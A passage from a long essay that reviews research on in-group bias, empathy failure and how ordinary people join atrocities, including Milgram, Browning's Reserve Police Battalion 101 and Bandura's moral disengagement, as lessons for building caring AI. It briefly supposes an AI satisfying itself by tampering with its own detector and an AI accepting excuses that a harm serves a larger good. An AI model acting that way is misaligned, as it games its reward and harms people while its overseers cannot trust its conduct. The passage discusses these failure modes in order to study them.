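A rival explanation gives upbringing a larger role. The psychologist David Lykken long argued that psychopaths begin as unusually fearless children. Many parents teach right from wrong by scolding and punishment, which have little effect on a child who isn't afraid of them, so an ordinary upbringing fails where a more skilful or affectionate one might have succeeded. On this view, psychopaths inherit a temperament that makes the usual training ineffective, and their capacity to care may be intact. Hyde's results, in which praise and encouragement weakened an inherited risk, fit this explanation well, as does the experience at Mendota, where staff stopped relying on punishment. An AI developer who followed Lykken would worry less about missing drives and more about whether the training method suits the learner.

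Evidence that parenting matters does not refute Byrnes, however, because his model allows for it. If sympathy is the product of an innate sensitivity and the child's experience, a very warm home can partly make up for low sensitivity, but not for zero sensitivity. Hyde's adoptive mothers were raising human toddlers, who presumably all had some response to other people that a parent could build on. Even the brains of Meffert's offenders could respond to a stranger's pain when they were asked to. An AI trained from scratch might start with no such response. Studies of human families cannot show what a good upbringing would do for that AI, because every child has human steering circuits. A developer could test this more directly by building a sympathy-like reward into one AI, leaving it out of another, and training both in the same way.

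## Why does ordinary empathy weaken or reverse for outsiders?

Few people are psychopaths, but almost everyone cares more about some people than others. Someone who would give a kidney to a brother may feel very little when they read that a flood has killed a thousand people abroad. Distance and ignorance explain some of this, as do old grievances between some groups. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find out how much favouritism would remain if he removed all three.

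### Groups made from nothing

*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes Tajfel's method. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. The experimenters assigned each boy at random to a group, such as the overestimators or the Klee group. They told him in private which group he was in and implied that his answers had determined it. Nobody knew who else was in his group, and the groups never did anything together.

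Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He never allocated anything to himself, so he could not profit from favouring his own side. For each division, he chose one pair of sums from a printed row. One row ran from 19 points for the boy in his own group and 25 for the boy in the other group, through 13 each, to 7 and 1. Choosing 19 and 25 gave the most to his groupmate and drew the most money from the experimenters. Choosing 7 and 1 gave his groupmate 12 fewer points, and its only attraction was that the other boy got 24 fewer and finished behind.

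*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) found that the boys favoured their own group and gave up other advantages to increase its lead. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that fairness also strongly influenced the choices, but when people did favour their own side, a bigger lead mattered more to them than a bigger payment. They were also less generous when both recipients came from the other group, even though generosity would have cost their own side nothing.

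Michael Billig and Tajfel later dropped the paintings and told participants that chance had decided the groups, but participants still favoured their own group. John Turner asked people to divide money between themselves and an anonymous partner, and they took less for themselves when the partner belonged to their group, so a meaningless label can also lead people to make a small sacrifice for someone.

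Mentioning groups at all may have led the boys to guess that the experimenters wanted groups to matter. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did sometimes acted against it. They add that a hint alone would not explain why the boys competed much more readily than they acted fairly or worked together to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Their explanation is that people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. In the experiment, money was the only basis for comparison.

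The reply is good, but it leaves open whether people are born with this readiness or learn it. Boys who have spent years in school teams already know what groups are usually for. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though the amount varied between societies. Experimenters can also increase the bias by stressing loyalty or competition beforehand, and reduce it by stressing equality. Some favouritism seems very widespread, and its strength depends partly on what people have learned.

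### Love of one's own or hostility to others?

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people could give something up to benefit somebody else. People cooperated modestly more with members of their own group. The difference was a *d* of 0.32, where *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a person dealing with an outsider about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if groups made no difference.

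People favoured their own group more when they could expect something in return. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so the giver has nothing to gain from kindness. The effect size (*d*) in these and similar games was only 0.19, compared with 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what the others do. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew that they shared a group than when only one of them knew. People seem to expect better treatment from their own side and to cooperate partly for that reason. Cooperating for that reason is prudence, so only the favouritism that remains when nobody can reciprocate is a good candidate for caring.

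Balliet and colleagues also asked whether people were being kind to insiders or harsh to outsiders. To tell these apart, researchers need a baseline, such as how people treat strangers whose group they don't know. The evidence favoured kindness to insiders, whom people treated better than the baseline on average, while treating outsiders no worse.

This is hard to reconcile with the boys who paid to put the other group behind. But in Tajfel's row of numbers, the insider could come out ahead only if the outsider lost, while many cooperation games involve no ranking. Competition seems to explain the difference, and it can affect feelings as well as choices. *Empathy During Crises*, a study of attitudes to refugees, cites research in which competition turned weak empathy into its opposite, so that people enjoyed a rival's pain and disliked a rival's pleasure.

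### The rival fan's pain

In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences*, Hein, Silani and colleagues (2010) used an existing rivalry between football fans. They scanned fans' brains while the fans watched another man in pain, who supported either their own team or a rival. Afterwards each fan could reduce the man's pain by accepting some physical pain himself.

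When the victim supported the same team, activity in the anterior insula best predicted helping. This region responds both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's, and fans with more activity there also reported more concern. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is closely involved in reward, best predicted refusing to help a victim who supported the rival team. Fans who thought worse of the rival also helped him less.

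So the refusals seem to have come from both weaker sympathy and a second response that pushed against helping, which Hein and colleagues call antagonistic. The fans may have enjoyed what they saw, and their low opinion of the rivals makes that more plausible. But the scans alone cannot establish pleasure, because the nucleus accumbens also responds to events that nobody enjoys.

More recent research supports the first half of this result better than the second. *Brain Functional Networks of Intergroup Empathy Bias* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) combined 19 brain-imaging studies and found that their results clustered in two places, one of them the left anterior insula. The method shows where studies report a difference but gives little information about its size, and some of the samples had only 25 to 30 people.

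Much larger studies have found the bias in what people say they feel. *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, by James Casey and colleagues, compared how people in the United States and the United Kingdom respond to political allies and opponents. PsyPost's *Study finds liberals show less empathy to political opponents than conservatives do* reports four preregistered experiments with 4,737 people in total. Both liberals and conservatives reported less empathy for opponents than for allies. The gap was larger among liberals, although in one of the four experiments the overall test for that difference fell just short of significance. Casey and colleagues attribute the difference to moral judgement. If they are right, strong moral convictions can narrow people's sympathy by giving them a reason to think someone doesn't deserve it.

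### When more empathy means less help

Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) argue in *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* that whether more empathy helps outsiders depends on who receives it. Parochial empathy is the gap between a person's empathy for the ingroup and for the outgroup. Suppose that Anna scores 90 for her own people and 60 for foreigners, while Ben scores 50 for both. Anna has more empathy than Ben even for foreigners, but she has a gap of 30 points and he has none. The paper's finding suggests that if the two sides come into conflict, Anna is more likely than Ben to support letting the foreigners suffer.

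In their first experiment, Bruneau and colleagues told American volunteers that they would join a team of English speakers in a puzzle contest against Arabic speakers. The volunteers read about 16 events in the players' lives, eight for each team, half of them good and half bad. A typical event was a player coming down with a serious illness. The researchers matched events to players at random, and the volunteers rated how good or bad each event made them feel. Afterwards they could earn ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent for each extra puzzle they solved. A week later they said what share of American visas should go to Arabs. They also divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

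Bruneau and colleagues analysed answers from 84 people and found a tiny average gap in empathy, 80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs, even though the volunteers identified about twice as strongly with their own side. But those with larger gaps did less for Arabs on every measure. The correlations were all above .24. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so the gap predicted how much people did for Arabs, though not necessarily strongly.

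Two further studies looked at Hungarians' treatment of refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. In all three settings, empathy for the outgroup was associated with more help and less support for harm, and empathy for the ingroup with the reverse. These associations held after the researchers took account of empathic concern, a person's general tendency to feel for others. The harm was mostly passive, such as withholding aid.

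These are correlations, and a prior dislike of Arabs could both reduce a person's empathy for them and make that person less generous. But the pattern fits interviews that Bruneau and colleagues cite, in which people who have carried out or attempted extreme violence against another group come across as strongly devoted to their own. Unlike a psychopath, who cares little about either side, a person who is dangerous in a conflict between groups may care a great deal about one of them.

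### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that could explain these results. In *Social drives 1*, he lists five ways Sympathy Reward, his name for the drive behind compassion, can fail to respond to someone who is suffering.

1. *The sufferer is out of mind.* Nobody feels sympathy for a person they aren't thinking about.
2. *The sufferer doesn't register as a person.* Byrnes thinks that the brain has an innate signal for "this is one of my own kind", triggered by faces, voices and ways of moving. Someone who looks only at a deformity, or who sees a worker as a sort of machine, may not set it off. Psychologists and historians dispute how far such dehumanization explains mass killing.
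3. *The sufferer seems to be an enemy.* An internal setting runs from friend to enemy, and when it turns negative, the other person's pain becomes rewarding.
4. *The sufferer seems unimportant.* Bodily arousal acts as a volume control. People react more strongly to a boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even if they like both equally, because more depends on the boss.
5. *The sufferer seems to be fine.* Sympathy follows how a person appears to be doing, which may be far from the truth.

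Byrnes draws this as a circuit, but it works roughly like a multiplication:

sympathy signal = noticed as a person (0 or 1) × friend or enemy (+1 to −1) × importance × how the person seems to feel

Suppose someone's pain counts as −10. If the sufferer is a close friend, with friendship and importance both at 1, the signal is −10 and the onlooker wants the pain to stop. A stranger with an importance of 0.05 produces a signal of only −0.5, which is easy to ignore. A hated rival, with friendship at −1 and importance at 1, produces a signal of +10. Low importance would then weaken empathy, while negative friendship would reverse it, so people could neglect most outsiders while wishing harm to only a few. That matches the mild favouritism in the cooperation games and the stronger antagonism of the football fans.

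The formula has more trouble explaining Bruneau's results, because sympathy for one person is not an input to the calculation for another. It could still account for them in at least two ways. First, anyone who hurts a friend is likely to become an enemy, so strong feeling for one's own side would make enemies faster. Second, helping one person often leaves someone else worse off. Byrnes accepts the second point and regards it as the main truth in *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom's 2016 argument for reasoned compassion over fellow feeling.

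*Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that the brain decides who is a friend partly by association. If good things, even just a meal, keep happening around a person, the brain's friend-or-enemy setting moves towards "friend". Byrnes says elsewhere that he is hazy on the details. He is confident that animals have innate ways of recognising their own species, but he calls the specific circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the friend-or-enemy setting consists of two groups of neurons that suppress each other, probably in the hypothalamus.

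In one suggestive experiment, rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. Byrnes points out that his circuit isn't needed to explain this, since rats might just find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also couldn't readily find evidence that rats plan to hurt rats they dislike.

A deeper problem is that a theory with five ways for empathy to fail can explain almost any failure. One reader objected that soldiers sometimes feel real compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from the uniform to the wound. The reader complained that the model seemed to gain parts as the discussion went on, and proposed measuring facial muscles while people thought about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes doubted this was worth doing, since he could easily explain either result. The psychological experiments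 described here fit his theory, but different results might have fitted it too, so they lend it only modest support.

### Why sympathy makes people look away

Whatever the details of the circuit, someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant to watch can end the unpleasantness by helping the friend or by looking away, and looking away usually takes less effort. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away.

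The other failures on Byrnes's list are just as convenient. A passer-by who feels bad about a beggar can decide that the beggar is a fraud, and so something of an enemy, or that he prefers living outdoors and is therefore fine. Byrnes thinks people do this without noticing, because the brain learns to repeat thoughts that bring relief. On this view, sympathy can produce callousness, because the more another person's pain upsets someone, the stronger their motive to find a reason why it doesn't count.

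He argues that people often do keep looking because other feelings and desires reinforce their sympathy. People like to think of themselves as compassionate, which he attributes to Approval Reward. Anxiety can hold their attention on something they would rather avoid. Love and a general wish for company keep people at a bedside.

In the diamond exercise that Alex Turner and Quintin Pope started from, the AI must not be able to satisfy itself by tampering with its detector. A person who looks away from a suffering friend is doing something similar. If Byrnes is right, a developer who gave an AI only something like human sympathy would copy this weakness without the other motives that partly make up for it in people.

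### Can training widen the circle?

The line between insiders and outsiders is so easy to draw that it might also be easy to move. Short interventions have had mixed results. In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) assigned people to new, competing teams. When participants had no personal information about the people on each team, they felt more empathy for their own, but the gap narrowed when they read a brief description of what was going on in each person's mind. On Byrnes's account, such a description would make a person harder to overlook.

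Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets (2025), in *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies*, tried to reproduce earlier reports that people could be motivated to feel more for outsiders. In five studies with 4,776 people, they could lower empathy but not raise it. This does not contradict the results of telling people about a particular stranger, which is different from encouraging them to be more empathetic in general. But general encouragement, which failed here, is closer to what trained caring would require.

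Contact is a slower method. Psychologists have studied it for about seventy years and have often found that people who mix with another group are less prejudiced against it. But tolerant people are more willing to mix in the first place, so to test whether contact itself reduces prejudice, researchers have to choose at random who mixes with whom.

Salma Mousa tested the effects of contact between Christians and Muslims in northern Iraq, in an experiment published in 2020. She organised amateur football leagues and randomly assigned Muslim players to some Christian teams and additional Christian players to the others. The Islamic State had driven the Christian players from their homes, and many of them distrusted Muslims. It was a demanding test, but the conditions were favourable because teammates share a goal and meet as equals.

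Within the league, contact improved how Christians treated Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, and to sign up for a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were more likely to be training with Muslims. The vote is the most encouraging of these results because it went to someone the voter had not played alongside.

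Mousa found little change away from football. The same players were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not consistently improve. Perhaps they had learned only that Muslim footballers are good company, which is narrower than the intended lesson. Visiting the restaurant also meant travelling to a city that Islamic State had recently controlled, so staying away did not necessarily show dislike. Even so, the result is not reassuring for developers who hope that an AI trained to be kind will remain kind in unfamiliar situations.

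The kind of contact matters too. In an experiment with cricket leagues in India, the economist Matt Lowe found that men made more friends from other castes when they played on the same team, while playing against other castes tended to have the opposite effect. Tajfel and Turner describe how the psychologist Muzafer Sherif let boys at holiday camps make friends, then put the friends in different groups and set the groups against each other, and the friendships quickly collapsed.

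Outside experiments, people can also avoid outsiders. Progress Focused's *The influence of self-selection and the negativity bias on intergroup contact* (2024) discusses a meta-analysis by Stefania Paolini and colleagues, who found that bad encounters affect attitudes more than good ones do, especially when people are free to avoid contact. Someone who stays away after one unpleasant meeting misses the pleasant ones that might have outweighed it.

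### People who care about strangers and animals

Optimists can accept nearly all of this and still point to exceptions. Some people give a kidney to a stranger they may never meet, and others spend their careers trying to improve conditions for chickens, which cannot return the favour. If human learning sometimes produces this kind of caring, that is enough to show that caring can extend beyond one's own group.

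Reciprocity cannot explain why one of these exceptions would give something to a hen, and although a wish for admiration may explain part of it, there are easier ways to be admired. But these people may not have come to care so widely through training. Abigail Marsh and colleagues found in 2014 that the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responded more strongly to frightened faces in people who had given a kidney to a stranger than in other people. Earlier studies had found unusually weak responses in psychopaths. The donors may have started out more sensitive than most people, in which case an ordinary upbringing would not produce many more of them. However, the researchers scanned them after they had donated, so the scans cannot show whether the sensitivity came first.

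Byrnes suggests a path that is open to more people. Someone considers a general principle, such as that nobody should suffer needlessly, and finds it appealing because sympathy has already made particular cases of suffering seem bad. The principle then also applies to people and animals they feel nothing for. On this account, Bloom's reasoned compassion develops from the empathy he criticises. The account also fits Nate Soares's example of the man who thinks over his pleasure in sneering at outsiders and gives it up.

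A principle can extend to people whom a feeling doesn't cover, but feelings can also override it. Byrnes says that people can partly control whether they see someone as a friend or an enemy, and that they tend towards whichever view feels better. Some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness, depending heavily on what they learn to admire from the company they keep. Reflection may therefore lead one person to sympathise with more people and another to justify hatred.

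Wider sympathy can also be misdirected. Byrnes gives the silly example of someone who works for the welfare of teddy bears. His real example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA, an effort Byrnes considers misplaced. Whether or not Byrnes is right about LaMDA, an AI that cared about everything that looked unhappy could devote much of its effort to things that feel nothing, and do less for people as a result.

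If Byrnes's account of the circuit is roughly correct, AI developers could copy human sympathy and leave out the switch that turns an enemy's pain into a reward. Some other sources of partiality would be harder to leave out. An AI that dealt with millions of people would still have to decide whose troubles to attend to first, and an error in that ranking could leave some people neglected even if the AI had no hostility toward them.

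## How do ordinary people come to take part in atrocities?

In most of the cooperation experiments, people were a little kinder to insiders but otherwise treated outsiders no worse than anyone else. Yet in wars and genocides, people with no record of violence have shot unarmed strangers at point-blank range. Perhaps they never cared about strangers, and only law and habit had made them behave decently. Perhaps they did care but gave way to other pressures. Or they may have cared so much about their own side that they thought it was right to kill for it. These possibilities matter for training an AI to care, because a missing value, an overridden value and a misdirected value need different remedies.

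### The offer at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg that helped murder the Jews of the Lublin district in occupied Poland. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed its actions from interrogations of 210 former members conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes the men as dock workers, lorry drivers, salesmen and clerks with an average age of 39, whom the army considered too old for the front. Nobody had selected them for their suitability as killers. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all the men had grown up before it took power, most of them in a social class that had opposed Nazism.

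Early on 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he told the men that they had to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot all the other Jews. He then said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man stepped out, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more men came forward. They handed in their rifles and waited for other duties.

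More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, and others stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Several shot one or two people and then asked to stop. Officers excused men who could not go on or had begun to miss on purpose. By dusk the battalion had shot about 1,500 people. The closing chapter of Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

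Fear of punishment explains little of this. A lieutenant who owned a timber business had refused to take part the day before. Trapp gave him a different assignment and continued to protect him, and the lieutenant was later promoted in Hamburg. Others who refused faced taunts and extra guard duty. According to Browning, in hundreds of postwar trials no defendant or lawyer could document a single case of dire punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

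The men were talking to prosecutors, and according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, fourteen of them went on trial in 1967 and five received prison terms. They therefore had good reason to play down any hatred of Jews. But they had no obvious reason to invent Trapp's offer, because it meant they could not claim they had no choice. Many said they had not heard it or could not remember it.

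### Browning and Goldhagen

Browning gives most weight to conformity. The battalion had orders to kill, but each man could decline. A man who did so left the "dirty work" to his comrades and seemed to be criticising them, and in a hostile country he had no other company. Most refusers therefore said they were too weak to shoot, and few said that shooting was wrong. This excuse made refusing easier, but it also reinforced the group's belief that a tougher man would have gone through with it.

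Ambition mattered too. The lieutenant and another refuser, a self-employed craftsman, explained that they had businesses at home and did not need careers in the police. Years of antisemitic propaganda and the war had also taught the men to think of Jews as part of the enemy, which made it easier to go along.

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used records from the same investigation to argue that most of the men killed because they thought it was right. He attributed this to a long-standing German antisemitism aimed at eliminating Jews from society. His evidence included cruelty that served no purpose, photographs the men took as mementoes, and how few accepted an offer to step out, even though doing so would have had little consequence for them. He also argued that conformity cannot explain what a majority does, because group pressure should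 have favoured refusal if most of the men had privately opposed the killing.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because each man could have taken the silence of the others for agreement. In a 1998 afterword answering Goldhagen, Browning points out that the battalion included fourteen men from Luxembourg. They had not grown up in German political culture, but as far as the scant evidence shows, they behaved much like the rest. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the policemen hardly mentioned it, so Browning leaves open how much it motivated the men.

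The men drank heavily and ate almost nothing the night after the shootings at Józefów, and afterwards nobody would talk about what had happened, so it is hard to believe that most were enthusiastic. But people can be distressed by shooting others without caring about them. In the following months the battalion mostly forced Jews onto trains to the extermination camp at Treblinka, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoners of war did much of the worst violence. The men later described these deportations with considerable detachment, although nearly everyone on the trains would die. If they had valued the victims' lives for their own sake, the deportations should have troubled them almost as much as the shootings did.

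Other details suggest that some of the men did care a little. Most of those at Józefów avoided shooting infants, despite their orders. Some on later patrols let people live when no zealous comrade was there to report it. These acts of mercy did nothing for the men's reputations.

Whatever concern the men had did not last. Browning argues that their brutalisation resulted from the killing rather than causing it, because they had seen almost no combat before Józefów. Several who were horrified on the first day later volunteered for firing squads. One lieutenant, who had once hurried his men away from Minsk to keep them out of killings there, eventually came to enjoy such killings. A value that other pressures override often enough may disappear, so an AI developer would have to worry both about whether a system has values and about what it learns from acting against them.

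### Milgram's experiments, condition by condition

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram, then at Yale University, studied how far people would go in hurting a stranger when told to. Each participant acted as the "teacher" in what seemed to be a study of memory. The teacher read out word pairs and gave the "learner" an electric shock for every mistake, moving up a row of switches that ended at 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. As the supposed voltage rose, the learner complained, screamed and demanded to be let out, and finally fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

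Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent gave the maximum shock, compared with the figure of about 65 per cent that most accounts report.

| Version of the experiment | Participants | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 40 | 62.5% |
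| The same, with women as teachers | 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves after giving instructions | 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters contradict each other | 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 10% |
| Another person presses the switch | 40 | 92.5% |
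| Teacher chooses the strength of the shocks | 40 | 2.5% |

When participants chose the shock level themselves (final row), one in 40 went to the maximum, which makes it hard to argue that people secretly enjoyed hurting the learner and only needed permission. Participants were also less willing to shock the learner when he was closer or meant more to them, as one would expect if they had some concern for him that could grow stronger or weaker. But most versions had only 40 participants, and the experimenter often departed from his script, so small differences between versions mean little.

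Browning sees some of the same patterns at Józefów as in Milgram's experiments. Men who stood close to the killing were more likely to drop out, and men who performed only one step in a longer process felt little responsibility for it. But Milgram never tested anything like Trapp's speech, in which the man in charge wept over his own orders and invited people not to follow them. The policemen had also known one another for some time, while Milgram's participants could expect never to see the experimenter again.

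Later researchers have obtained similar results, though usually at lower voltages. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) tested 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be released. Seventy per cent were ready to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. In Milgram's experiment, 79 per cent of those who passed 150 volts continued to the end. At that rate, about 55 per cent of Burger's sample would have reached the maximum. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role in Poland pressed every switch up to 150 volts. According to an article in Scientific American, there have been 20 replications around the world, some closer to the original than others.

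### Did the participants obey, agree or disbelieve?

Milgram thought that people in a hierarchy come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for what they do. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher think that Milgram's participants were helping with a cause they believed in. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney call this engaged followership and argue that people went on giving shocks to the extent that they identified with the experimenter and his science more than with the learner.

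Critics of the view that Milgram's participants were simply obeying orders rely partly on the experimenter's four standard responses to hesitation. The first was a polite "Please continue", the second said that the experiment required it, and the last said that the participant had no other choice. The last was the most direct order, so it should have worked best if people were simply obeying, but it worked worst. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) restaged the study in *Shock Treatment* and found that almost everyone refused after hearing it.

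This comparison is flawed because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth instruction. To avoid this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Birney ran a separate experiment in 2014 that used a milder unpleasant task and gave each participant only one kind of instruction. The appeal to the needs of the experiment again worked best, which is better evidence for their view.

Haslam and colleagues conclude that people who commit atrocities are usually convinced that they are doing good. They argue that historical evidence also supports this. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, was Milgram's model of a thoughtless official, yet he challenged his superior Heinrich Himmler when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary.

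Evidence from Milgram's archive complicates both accounts. The British Psychological Society describes a study of interviews with 46 participants who had given the maximum shock. Just under 60 per cent said at least once that they had been following instructions, but most doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, a PsyPost article, reports a reanalysis which found that people's behaviour varied with how far they believed the set-up was real. Someone who guesses that the learner is an actor can press the switch without overriding any concern for him. But some participants may have claimed disbelief afterwards to excuse themselves, and nobody can now tell how many did.

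The tapes also raise a problem for engaged followership. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked whether obedient participants had followed the instructions for the memory test (PsyPost, *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, 2026). They coded 136 sessions and found that the people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the full procedure (Robbins, *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*). Anyone devoted to the science should have wanted to keep the test valid, though a person who is badly upset can also make mistakes in a task he believes in. Birney (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, cites several studies in which participants remained aware of the learner's distress and sensitive to it while they kept shocking him. For the participants who believed the shocks were real, that looks more like overridden concern than indifference.

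### The coached guards at Stanford

Textbooks usually pair Milgram's work with the prison experiment that Philip Zimbardo ran at Stanford University in 1971. Zimbardo randomly assigned healthy young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock jail and ended the study after six days because of the guards' cruelty. In the published account, he claimed that the role of guard had been enough to produce this cruelty.

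In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published findings from the archives of the Stanford Prison Experiment and interviews with 15 of its participants. Le Texier found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. Nobody had told the guards that they were experimental subjects too, so they could think of themselves as helping the researchers. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes coaching meant to produce fear, boredom and powerlessness, including with blindfolds and strip searches. In a similar study broadcast by the BBC, nobody coached the guards, and they did not establish a tyranny. By March 2025 the problems were serious enough that Retraction Watch published an article titled *Should Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* (2025).

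The experiment therefore shows at most that some people will be harsh when a project's organisers tell them it needs harshness, which is close to engaged followership. It cannot show that a uniform and a little authority make decent people cruel. Browning had found an "uncanny resemblance" between Zimbardo's guards and the men of Battalion 101, because both groups had some enthusiasts, a compliant middle and a few who held back. Le Texier's findings remove that support for Browning's argument, but they do not affect the evidence from Józefów, which comes from the policemen's testimony.

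### How people excuse themselves

The best-known account of how people violate their own moral standards is the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. It holds that most people avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this self-condemnation in a particular case without giving up the standard. They tell themselves that the harm serves a good purpose or that somebody else is responsible, or they call the harm by a milder name. They can also avoid looking at the results, blame the victims or think of them as less than human.

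Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested two of these methods in 1975. They told male students to supervise groups making decisions and to punish poor decisions with shocks, choosing an intensity from 1 to 10. Nobody actually received a shock. Some students believed they alone set the intensity, while others believed the victims would get the average of three supervisors' choices. Some also overheard an assistant describe the group as perceptive and understanding, others heard it described as an "animalistic, rotten" bunch, and the rest heard nothing about its character. Students gave stronger shocks when they shared the responsibility, and much stronger ones to people described as animalistic. When punishment failed to improve the decisions, they increased the shocks most for these people.

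Trapp's speech at Józefów gave the policemen several excuses of this kind. He said that the orders came from above and that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. If Bandura is right, many of the policemen kept their ordinary objection to murder but learned reasons why it did not apply that day.

An AI could have the same fault. It might value people's welfare in most situations and still accept a plausible argument that someone else is responsible, or that a harm serves a larger good. More training in kindness might not help much, because the AI would already be kind. Developers would do better to expose it to such excuses during training and penalise it for acting on them. They could also test for the fault by removing the excuse and seeing whether the behaviour improves, as it did when Milgram let people choose the shock level themselves.

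### Does dehumanization lead to killing?

Dehumanization, meaning perceiving or treating people as less than fully human, is on Bandura's list, but many writers treat it as a separate explanation of atrocity. If people feel sympathy only for those they recognise as human, they could harm others without having any sympathy to override. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to vermin, and propagandists in other genocides have used similar language.

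The psychologist Harriet Over disputed this explanation in 2021. She pointed out that people also compare those they love to animals, as when they call their own children little monkeys. Propagandists who call a group vermin also accuse it of treachery, greed and conspiracy, faults that only humans can have. Killers often go out of their way to humiliate their victims, which would be pointless if they thought the victims could not feel shame. Over argues that much of what researchers call dehumanization may be intense dislike of people whom the haters know to be human. The 1975 experiment does not separate the two, since "animalistic" denies people some of their humanity but "rotten" only condemns their character.

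An analysis of Nazi propaganda by Alexander Landry, Ram Orr and Kayla Mere (2022) lends some support to each side. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists increasingly portrayed Jews as lacking the capacity to feel. After the mass killing began, they attributed more planning and intention to Jews, as one would to a dangerous enemy. A reader could learn to disregard Jews' suffering while fearing their supposed schemes.

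Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) suggest that dehumanization contributes to violence done for practical gain but not to violence seen as deserved. In their surveys, people who attributed less thought and feeling to the victims were more likely to support harm that served a practical purpose, such as sweatshop labour or drone strikes that also killed civilians, but no more likely to support harm that people see as deserved, such as the death penalty. In experiments, dehumanizing descriptions made participants more willing to hurt a stranger for money, but no more willing to hurt one who had behaved immorally. When participants imagined punishing someone, they sometimes even attributed more humanity to that person, since it makes little sense to punish something that cannot understand what it did wrong.

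These experiments used imagined harm, so they cannot show what happened in the woods near Józefów. But they suggest that teaching an AI to recognise everyone as a person would protect people only from harm that depends on not seeing them as people, and not from harm the AI had judged they deserved.

### Violence that feels like a duty

In *Virtuous Violence* (2015), Alan Fiske, an anthropologist, and Tage Rai claim that most violence, including much that horrifies outsiders, is morally motivated. By this they mean that the person feels obliged to do it, not that it is right. People use violence to protect their group, enforce obedience, get even or give someone what they think he deserves. A father who kills his daughter for the family's honour may love her and hate what he is doing, yet believe a decent man would have to do it.

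Bandura could reply that these moral beliefs are excuses. Someone who killed for money or out of fear will prefer to say that he was doing his duty, and Bandura's list includes moral justification. But if the belief is an excuse, the person already wants to act for another reason and uses the belief to quieten his conscience. If it is his motive, he may act without being asked and at a cost to himself, and feel guilty when he fails to act.

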